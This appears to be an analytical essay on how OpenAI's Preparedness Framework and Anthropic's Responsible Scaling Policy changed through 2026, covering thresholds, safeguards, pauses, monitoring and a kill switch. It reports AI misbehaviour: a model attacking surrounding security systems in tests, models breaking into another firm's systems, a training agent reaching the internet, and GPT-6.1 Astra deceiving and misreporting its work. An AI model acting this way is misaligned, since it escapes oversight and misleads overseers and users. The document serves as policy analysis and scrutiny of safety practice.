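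But OpenAI could have replaced the test and kept a fixed target. For example, it could have required that skilled attackers who spend 500 hours trying still fail to get help that a novice could use. Instead, the company chooses for each release how to measure a safeguard and how well it must perform, when it already knows which safeguards it has and which model it wants to launch.

The 2023 rule also left OpenAI room for discretion. OpenAI called its own risk levels "speculative", and its sample scorecard had "X%" in place of passing marks. OpenAI could also lower a model's score by offering it only to trusted parties. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the document but found it very vague in places and wrote that it depended on "honoring its spirit". OpenAI had always needed judgement to decide what counted as medium, but after April 2025 it also had to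 judge how much risk was acceptable, and outsiders could no longer ask what a safeguarded model had scored.

In an update for the Paris AI summit, dated 7 February 2025, OpenAI (2025) still wrote that "currently" it could deploy only models scoring medium or below. Less than ten weeks later, it replaced that rule and abolished the "low" and "medium" levels, on the grounds that they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. That is an odd description of "medium", which the release rule had named, although "medium or below" had always meant the same as "below high".

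Some of the 2025 changes made the framework stricter. OpenAI promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. It also lowered the threshold for the Critical level in cybersecurity. In 2023, one way for a model to reach that level was to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", which hardly any model could do. The 2025 version requires this only for many well-protected critical systems.

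| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Score of medium or below with safeguards | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a High model |
| Further development | Score of high or below with safeguards | Halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
| When to test | Before, during and after training, and whenever effective computing power more than doubles | Before deployment, and during development if forecasts justify it |
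| Retrained versions | Test versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse | Fine-tune where the form of access calls for it, as with published weights |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of the scores, at intervals OpenAI chooses | Outside tests if OpenAI thinks them warranted and can arrange them |
| Emergency drills | At least one a year, as a recommendation | Lower priority, in favour of continuous attack testing |

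### The categories and tests OpenAI dropped

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework in 2025. Under the 2023 version, it would have rated a model "high" if the model could persuade people as effectively as a leader able to change a whole country, and would have withheld the model until safeguards reduced that ability. OpenAI now handles persuasion through its usage policies, misuse investigations and Model Spec, which publicly describes how its models should behave. None of these requires a model to meet any condition before release.

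OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which is limited to disasters, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Yet in 2023 it had included persuasion under nearly the same definition of catastrophe. A model that helped swing an election might kill nobody and still do damage that a cautious company would want to prevent, so the decision depended on which harms OpenAI chose to count.

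OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of "research categories", which it studies without tying them to a release threshold. Its reasons were that a private company cannot test for these risks properly, because much of the necessary knowledge is classified, and that a would-be bomb-maker also needs fissile material. OpenAI also split up its old category of model autonomy. It kept a threshold for models that speed up AI research, but moved a model's ability to act for long periods without direction, and its ability to survive and copy itself, to the research list.

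The change to testing drew the most pointed criticism. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee whose concerns Fortune reported, objected that OpenAI had backed away from testing fine-tuned versions of its models without saying so openly. He accepted that people could disagree about whether such tests were necessary, and thought it better to withdraw a promise than to keep it on paper and ignore it. The documents support his complaint. One of the twelve changes listed at the back of the new framework describes OpenAI's approach to drawing out a model's full abilities, but does not mention that the 2023 promise was broader.

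OpenAI had some reason to narrow the promise. Few people can retrain a model that they reach only through the company's servers, and the 2025 framework still requires tests on a version that almost never refuses. The company also committed to reassessing a model before letting customers fine-tune it. It applied this rule to gpt-oss a few months later, when it retrained the model as an attacker would. But the 2023 tests were also useful for models kept on the company's servers, because retraining can reveal abilities that ordinary questioning misses, and a thief who copied the weights could retrain them without going through OpenAI.

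### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI saw its models quickly get better at hacking before any of them reached the High threshold in cybersecurity. On one capture-the-flag exercise, scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), the company was planning as though each new model could be High. In February 2026 it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first it treated as High in cybersecurity.

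Some critics claimed that the release broke California's AI safety law, as Not For Private Gain (2026) recounted in September. The state can penalise a developer for failing to follow the safety framework it published to comply with that law, so the meaning of an ambiguous phrase in a voluntary policy can become a legal question.

OpenAI's rules for a High cybersecurity model leave room for dispute over which models need extra safeguards. They require strong safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, before "large-scale internal deployment". On its own, that requirement covers every High model that OpenAI's staff use widely. But OpenAI's explanation of the danger describes a model that could get around the company's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions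 without human direction. On a narrower reading, only a model with both abilities needs the extra safeguards.

Another passage is equally ambiguous. OpenAI requires a report on misalignment safeguards "if a model has High or Critical capabilities" in any tracked area, which favours the broad reading. However, that sentence appears in the entry for long-range autonomy, so someone defending the narrow reading could argue that it applies only to models with that ability.

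The narrow reading would let OpenAI make one more judgement in its own favour. The company put long-range autonomy on its research list partly because it could not yet measure such abilities rigorously. It would therefore be using an unsettled test to decide whether a safeguard was necessary. Later results also suggest that the broad reading is the wiser policy. In tests that OpenAI published in September, GPT-5.6 Sol, a High model, tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs instead of solving the task. OpenAI had switched off the production safeguards and used very hard tasks, so the figure does not describe ordinary use.

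In September, Not For Private Gain reported the accusation but no ruling on it by a court or regulator. OpenAI had still not revised the wording, although in May it had published a separate framework for its legal duties. Any later complaint under the California law would probably depend on that framework.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of tests and expert opinion, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company therefore began applying its strictest rules on suspicion. This was a cautious standard of evidence, since tests can rarely rule out an ability entirely. It follows the framework, which also covers models that OpenAI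 only forecasts will become Critical.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access, but let other work on the model continue. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, where the model acts through software tools instead of only answering questions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the company had voluntarily told the government about the delay. Axios thought this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking fears. Anthropic had restricted who could use Mythos Preview in April, but that model was already finished.

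The announcement came while OpenAI was dealing with another safety problem. In July, its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and the company had responded by pausing some frontier training for two weeks. The restrictions of 7 August are better evidence of how OpenAI applies its framework than that pause, which was a reaction to an accident.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework and described its new controls in more detail. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many smaller jobs involving Astra remained on hold. It prioritized safety research when moving work to the more secure systems. The new monitoring checks a model's internal activity as the model produces each piece of text and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30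 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false.

OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August. On 1 September, it formally placed Astra at the Critical threshold. In the same announcement, it stated that Astra's safeguards already "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so it could release the model. It released Astra on 3 September, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. The public release came 27 days after the first suspicion.

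OpenAI had strong evidence for the designation. Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during that test. In work led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and, separately, gained full control of a well-protected operating system. There is little reason to suspect OpenAI of exaggerating, since it stood to lose time and sales by classifying its own model as more dangerous.

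The evidence that the safeguards were sufficient is harder to assess. When OpenAI tested whether its models could be tricked into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰).

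In addition to refusals, OpenAI uses classifiers, stricter limits for suspicious accounts, and monitoring that follows a user across conversations. It also initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. These layers could make a successful attack much less likely than the refusal rate suggests, but OpenAI's announcement included no estimate of their combined effect, and an outsider cannot calculate one from a single layer.

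OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave without a malicious user. Astra never attacked the security systems in the tests where GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 56% of runs. That is encouraging but leaves some uncertainty. A model that made no such attempt in 300 tests, for example, could still do so in as many as about 1% of runs. Even that rate could matter for a model that people run millions of times.

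### Safeguards written after the model arrived

In the 2025 framework, OpenAI listed example safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. It wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the document before any model reached that level. It said it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

Astra arrived before the update. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising its protections "at the moment of need" instead of drawing on standards it already had. The group credited the company with seeing the problem and slowing its training, but argued that a framework revised in response to a serious incident, rather than before one, is not serving its purpose.

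The objection is partly that OpenAI missed the update it had expected to make. This is true, although "expect" is weaker than a promise, much like the OpenAI Charter's forecast about publishing. The more serious complaint is that OpenAI should have halted all development of Astra when it had no Critical standard to apply. Instead, it paused only the work that fell short of requirements it was just introducing.

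OpenAI has not answered the objection point by point. The closest it came to a reply was on 18 August, before the group published its criticism, when it conceded that the existing framework was no longer enough. OpenAI could also argue that its August announcements did specify safeguards, and that the framework does not require those safeguards to be written into it. On that view, work that met the new controls could properly continue, and OpenAI halted the rest.

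This defence fits the rule's wording but defeats much of its purpose. With a standard written in advance, a company can recognise that its protections are inadequate even when it badly wants to proceed. OpenAI wrote the Astra standard while it was building the Astra safeguards, and within 25 days of its first warning it concluded that the safeguards were sufficient. That conclusion may well have been right, but outsiders could not compare it with anything OpenAI had committed to earlier.

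There is a reasonable case for waiting, because safeguards written in April 2025 would probably have missed the weaknesses in OpenAI's research systems that it had not planned for and learned about from the July incident. But OpenAI could have set a minimum in 2025 and added to it later. For example, it could have required monitoring of all work with a suspected Critical model, as it did in August 2026.

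### A cancelled release and a second pause

OpenAI planned to follow Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra in October, for use in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had called off the release, which the company confirmed. Stanciuc wrote that the new model was more deceptive in testing than its predecessor and sometimes misreported its own work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "model laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its permissions and reporting honestly to users.

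GPT-6.1 Astra is one of the clearest cases in which OpenAI's own tests stopped a product. The restriction fits the faults the company named when it announced the decision, since a model that misreports its work can mislead every customer who relies on it. OpenAI did not say how honest the model would have needed to be to pass. It also decided to put the work into making its next models safer, so outsiders cannot check whether a corrected version would have met the same standard.

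The cancellation also goes beyond a narrow reading of the framework, which concerns severe harm, because a false progress report is usually only a nuisance. But OpenAI had placed the Astra line at the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and a model with such skills is more dangerous if it exceeds its permissions and hides what it has done. OpenAI had made this point on 1 September, when it listed unauthorised action by the model itself as one of the two dangers its safeguards had to cover.

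On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training found a limited route to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, investigated, and added two independent layers of protection, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

The monitoring system flagged the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the job until about two and a half hours after that. In August the company had said it expected staff to pause an activity if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within half an hour. If this alert was top-priority, OpenAI took roughly five times as long as its own limit allowed, a month after setting it. The 11-day pause that followed seems much stronger than the harm required, which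 suggests that the company was more worried about the gap in its defences than about the questions the agent had asked.

In October, OpenAI said it would no longer let frontier models access the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

### What the decisions cost OpenAI

OpenAI gave up nothing when it rewrote the release rule in 2025. Several of its decisions in 2026 were more expensive.

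| Decision in 2026 | What OpenAI gave up | What limited the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing Astra in August | Research time, an earlier release, and computing power for monitoring | It released the model 27 days after the first warning |
| Holding back its largest training run | Progress on later versions of Astra | It restarted the run on 28 August |
| Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra | A new product for October | GPT-6 Astra was already on sale |
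| Pausing training and tests in September | 11 days of work on its most capable models | It resumed with added protections |
| Training without the internet | Practice on live websites, and the effort of rebuilding its research systems | Models can still use the internet after training |

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but the only figure it gave was for monitoring overhead, which was about 20% and varied widely between kinds of work. This overhead applies to every monitored job for as long as the rule lasts, so it may eventually cost more than the pauses. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) similarly concluded that containing autonomous models may now take substantial computing resources.

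The cancellation is the best evidence of sincerity, because OpenAI dropped a product shortly before its developer conference, when it had the most reason to show one. The pauses are harder to interpret. A company whose models have just broken into another firm's systems has commercial and legal reasons to stop and repair its own systems, and might have paused without any safety framework. Slowing Astra is a better test of the framework, since OpenAI acted on test results before the model had harmed anyone. Even so, OpenAI already had to rebuild much of the same infrastructure after the July incident, which made the slowdown a smaller sacrifice.

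### The rules of November 2026

On 18 November, OpenAI described its current practice in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model goes through research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and public release. Before each move to the next stage, it must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may halt training or drop the release, 日本時事新聞 reported.

The main protection differs by stage. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring because it does not think training a model to behave well is enough yet to prevent harm. Models at this stage have not finished safety training, and researchers may run them at a scale no customer would. OpenAI gave the example of setting 10,000 agents to work together on a famous mathematics problem.

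OpenAI treats the move from research to staff use as a major increase in danger, since employees use the model for real work, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model respects security limits and whether its reasoning is open enough to monitor. Under the 2023 rule, the main check came before release to customers. The new review comes earlier, between research and staff use, and addresses the risk that a model does serious damage before any customer sees it.

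When OpenAI releases a model publicly, it runs further safety tests, publishes a system card and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. Two days before it published these rules, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company on a trial basis. Outside assessors could partly provide the second opinion, missing since 2025, on how much protection the word "sufficiently" requires.

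The most exact of the new rules is about stopping a model. OpenAI can now cut off the output of any research job within 35 seconds of an order, through a central system that does not depend on each researcher's own code. If that system fails, frontier models in research also stop. The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, but most of the delay in September came before that point. OpenAI has partly addressed this by having the system automatically stop a job when it detects a model reaching the internet. For misbehaviour that no automatic rule covers, the response time still depends on when a person decides to act.

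## Anthropic's commitment to pause

In 2023, Anthropic named a condition under which it would have to order a pause. That was a harder promise than being able to stop a model quickly, as OpenAI now can with a research model within 35 seconds of an order. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026, after smaller amendments had already changed when it would apply.

### How the 2023 pause worked

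In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its "scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures" for the relevant level. Scaling means training larger models with more computing power. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, quoted this sentence and replied that the conditions were "very clear" and appeared in big bold type on the second page, as thezvi recounts in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

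The pause depended on the AI Safety Levels. Each level matched a degree of dangerous ability with protections against misuse and theft of the model's weights. Anthropic calls this a conditional, or if-then, commitment. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have stricter protections in place. If those protections were not ready, it had to stop scaling, withhold the model, or both.

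Anthropic had left the higher levels largely undefined, so its promise to define Level 4 before its models reached Level 3 was important. Without that promise, the company could have met the Level 3 requirements and kept scaling with no further conditions.

Anthropic could avoid a pause by finishing its protections in time, which was the purpose of the policy. The amendment clause also let it avoid one by raising the capability level that called for protections, weakening the required protections, or deleting the duty to pause. Over nine versions of the policy, Anthropic did each of these at least once.

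| Version | Date | Changes that bear on a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Creates the duty to pause if protections fall behind |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Keeps the duty; turns the autonomy threshold into a prompt for more tests |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Drops the promise to define the next level in advance; splits the threshold for AI research in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes more insiders from Level 3 security |
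| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Removes the duty; adds public goals and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | States that Anthropic is free to pause; clarifies the threshold for AI research |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrows the threshold for AI research |

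### The shortfalls of October 2024

After a year under the policy, Anthropic reported four ways it had not met the letter of its own rules. Two were the late round of tests and the replaced placeholder tasks. The other two matter more for a pause because they could lead Anthropic to underestimate its model, and a company that does so may never notice that it should stop.

Some of Anthropic's tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as asking it to reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. A model that completes a task on 20% of single attempts would succeed at least once in five independent attempts 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). That difference could have decided whether the model counted as dangerous under the 2023 policy, which set a 50% threshold for autonomy. In one field, Anthropic had also not designed its tests to establish the sixfold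 safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. It concluded that it needed better tracking of its own compliance and "more flexibility" in its policies. In three of the four cases, it amended or clarified the rule it had fallen short of. For the weak tests, it began systematically tracking the gaps.

The company had practical reasons for most of this. It had found that testing every three months pushed its teams to test often rather than well. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because a predetermined test can miss a new danger or raise an alarm too early. Staff now had to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold. This is an improvement because it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, but an outsider can check a test score much more easily than an argument.

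Anthropic offered little evidence that the risk was lower. It had chosen the original autonomy threshold while still learning about the threat, and it weakened that threshold because it had changed its mind about which abilities called for Level 3 protections. It stated this change openly, and its new view may be right. Anthropic still had a duty to pause, but that duty now depended on looser terms.

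### Two amendments before Level 3

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level before reaching the one below it. Hubinger had cited this promise in his reply to the critic, as a commitment to set conditions that would halt scaling after Level 3. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups, and said it would instead review its whole list of thresholds each time it strengthened its protections. It gave no evidence about risk, but the change was mainly to how the policy was drafted. The same version added thresholds above those that called for Level 3, including one for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme.

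The amendment of 14 May 2025 was shorter and more controversial. Level 3 security already did not require protection against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. Anthropic revised a footnote to exclude all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. It activated its Level 3 protections later that month.

Anthropic argued that a trick for defeating the safeguards was a likelier danger than theft, and noted that few employees were capable of stealing a model. It also argued that the danger from automated AI research was sabotage by the AI system itself, which does not depend on anyone stealing the weights.

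Having few people who could steal the weights does not by itself make the risk small, because a single employee who stole and published them would permanently give everyone a model without safeguards. Anthropic would also need to show that theft was unlikely or that a thief would keep the copy private, and it published no estimate of either.

In April 2026 thezvi complained that Anthropic's requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient". The complaint fits this amendment better than any other because of when the amendment was made. Staff who are about to apply a standard read it closely and may find that it demands too much, which would be an innocent reason to change it. They may also find that they cannot meet it. Anthropic could have settled which explanation was right by publishing an assessment of its security against the old wording.

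Despite the exclusion, Anthropic did consider its own employees a threat. Its plans for Level 3, published in October 2024, included requiring more than one person to authorise access to the weights and planting fake weights to catch thieves. But Anthropic described those plans as non-binding, and after May 2025 a failure to stop a skilled insider could no longer put it in breach of the standard or force a pause.

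### Why Anthropic removed the duty

Anthropic released version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and wrote that the policy had worked well in some ways. It said it had built better classifiers for blocking dangerous requests because it needed to meet Level 3, that the burden had been manageable, and that other companies had adopted similar frameworks.

But the thresholds had proved much harder to apply than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, though passing did not show that they were dangerous either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a study ended, more powerful models were available.

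Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which judged that security able to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. Anthropic also argued that pausing while less careful rivals continued could make the world less safe. It could have kept the promise by writing easy requirements for Levels 4 and 5, but it thought this would go against the policy's intent.

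These reasons do not include a fall in the danger. By its own account, Anthropic had already lost its best argument that biological risk was low by the time it removed the duty. It kept its existing protections, and Williams and Freund, the GovAI researchers who reviewed the new version, stressed that it had weakened only its promises about future ones. They also described a perverse incentive in the old policy. A company has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so brings enormous expense or a pause.

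Anthropic replaced the duty with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals, and a promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, it must assess the overall risk from its models and explain why the benefits justify that risk. It must also admit when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous.

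The goals vary in difficulty. On 2 April, 37 days after publishing the Roadmap, Anthropic announced that it had met two of them: launching ambitious research projects on security and completing an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is much easier than finishing it, and Anthropic replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

Williams and Freund thought the reports would make the company more open but could not replace the signal a pause would have sent. A pause would have credibly shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have moved governments to act. They argued that a report in which the company called the risk unacceptable and then defended going ahead would not have the same effect.

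### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Most critics of the change did not ask Anthropic to keep the old policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called it "obviously unworkable" and thought the company was right to abandon it, but he objected that Anthropic had led people to rely on it. He said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would prevent them from backing out later, and that some had said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

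The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had never believed in the policy, and wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had. Hubinger had once thought there was a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would force it to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on whether they would, and the market's probability had fallen to about 0% by April 2026.

Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, defended the change. He wrote that the company had misjudged how favourable the political climate would be by 2026, and that the new commitments still had "some heft" because outsiders could verify more of them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, argued that nobody yet knows enough to choose binding commitments wisely. According to thezvi, Karnofsky also says he has a document on when he would favour a unilateral pause. If Anthropic published a list of such conditions, even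 as guidance, outsiders would again have some idea of when to expect a pause.

After the change, Hubinger maintained that he had claimed only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, never that they would stay in place. The text supports him, since Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy and had included an exception for reckless rivals. But few people who read "we commit to pause" in bold type would have thought it meant that the company would pause unless it later rewrote the sentence. Williams and Freund also found that Anthropic had failed to correct the impression that the commitment was binding. The charge that Anthropic let people rely on more than it had promised is therefore stronger than the charge that it broke its own rules.

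### The moving threshold for AI research

While Anthropic was removing its duty to pause, it also kept rewriting the threshold that mattered most for its own work. It had added a threshold for automated AI research in October 2024 because it feared that AI systems able to speed up AI development could create new dangers faster than anyone could assess them. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two. A model would cross the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and the upper one if it could dramatically accelerate progress.

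If a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed this threshold. Two weeks later, in version 3.0, it removed both the threshold and the requirement. Its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 softened the effect of this change, and its Risk Reports cover similar topics.

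The remaining threshold in Anthropic's version 3.0 was a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April the company settled that this meant doubling the pace of progress, and it later gave an example. If more computing power and better algorithms each contribute a factor of 3 in a normal year, together they contribute a factor of 9. Two normal years would give 9 × 9, so Anthropic would look for a factor of about 81 in one year.

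In July, Anthropic added an exception for AI tools that only offset a slowdown. For example, AI tools might keep the yearly factor at 9 when a chip shortage would otherwise have cut it to 3. The tools would have doubled the pace, because one year would bring as much progress as two years at the slower rate (3 × 3 = 9), but the company would be moving no faster than before the shortage. Anthropic would not count this, reasoning that if the two effects kept cancelling out, progress would continue at its old rate and would not keep accelerating.

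That reasoning suits a threshold meant to detect runaway progress, but it makes crossing the threshold depend on more than the models' capabilities. If the shortage in the example ended, the yearly factor could jump from 9 to 81, and Anthropic would cross the threshold without any change in its models. It would then have less time to prepare than if it had counted the models' contribution earlier.

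Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", meaning hard to turn into something measurable. The company wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Nobody can observe how fast the company would have moved without its AI tools, and AI progress has no agreed unit. Under the July text, Anthropic would therefore cross the threshold if progress were twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation had plausibly caused much of the doubling. It would also cross the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

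Anthropic has made its thresholds harder to cross in some ways and easier in others. Its May rewrite of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons did both. A model must now be able to substitute for one of a few world-leading specialists, rather than just give an expert team significant help. But the weapon now only has to threaten harm on the scale of COVID-19, while the earlier text required far greater damage.

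### The threshold in use

The research threshold soon mattered. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it also wrote that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

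The public sentence was true but omitted how close the judgment was. Anthropic was supposed to make up for the loss of its pause commitment by disclosing in Risk Reports how much danger it saw. On the question that came closest to a threshold, the public learned about much of the uncertainty from an outside reviewer three months later.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Its companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers, which is both a safety reason and a commercial one.

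METR estimated that Anthropic was by then making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In early November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, compared its findings with the July wording, which was still the latest version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold.

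Anthropic removed its duty to pause less than five months before its models plausibly reached the level of ability it had worried about most. The old policy would have required it to stop or publicly amend the policy if it reached a threshold without the required protections. Under the new policy, it had to decide whether its own estimate of 2 was accurate, and confirming the estimate would not automatically have required a pause.

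### A freedom to pause and a duty to pause

When Anthropic announced version 3.1 in April, it wrote that it remained free to pause development "in any circumstances in which we deem them appropriate". In the policy, the company also wrote that it would "strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer even where no commitment requires one.

A duty to pause affects a company's planning long before anyone pauses. Suppose staff expect to finish a model in June and its protections in September. If the company must not release the model unprotected, its managers know the launch will slip three months unless they move engineers onto the protections now. If waiting is optional, they can put off the decision until June, when customers are expecting the model and a rival may have just released one. Anthropic credits this kind of pressure with producing its Level 3 protections. It hopes the Roadmap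 will create the same pressure, but missing a Roadmap goal embarrasses the company without delaying a launch.

A duty also gives other people something to enforce. Anthropic's employees can report a breach of the policy anonymously, and an outside firm checks about once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures. Neither would have a breach to report if Anthropic chose not to do something the policy only permits.

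One advantage of this freedom is that a company can more readily admit its model is dangerous when the admission won't automatically force it to stop. Anthropic's warning to shareholders that it might soon cross the research threshold may be an example, though securities law gave the company a strong reason to disclose this anyway.

### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic used its freedom that autumn. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing so fast since the summer that developers had to slow down to let their safety work catch up. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data.

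According to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". It wanted to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the delay.

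This reason is very close to the condition in the 2023 policy. Anthropic was able to train a more powerful model, judged that its protections were not good enough for that model, and waited. But no rule required it to wait, and it chose both the standard and the length of the wait. In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable", and added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

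The company took other steps at the same time. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), it is moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to alignment, security and monitoring, after moving dozens in earlier months. It limited its staff's use of one frontier model until it had tested the model further. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers for detecting misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

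Some readers doubted the delay was real. One commenter on LessWrong asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend its computing power on the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. The announcement alone cannot rule this out. But moving over 100 specialists off the company's main commercial work is harder to explain as part of a normal training cycle, and many employees would know if the delay were a sham.

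The delay may also achieve little. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used its model to estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small mainly because research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can start the postponed run with better methods. Amodei himself expects smaller-scale work to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

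Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both descriptions can be right, since a delay can use up much of a company's lead over its rivals while hardly changing when the world faces a dangerous model. The delay is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic was willing to give up than of how much it improved safety.

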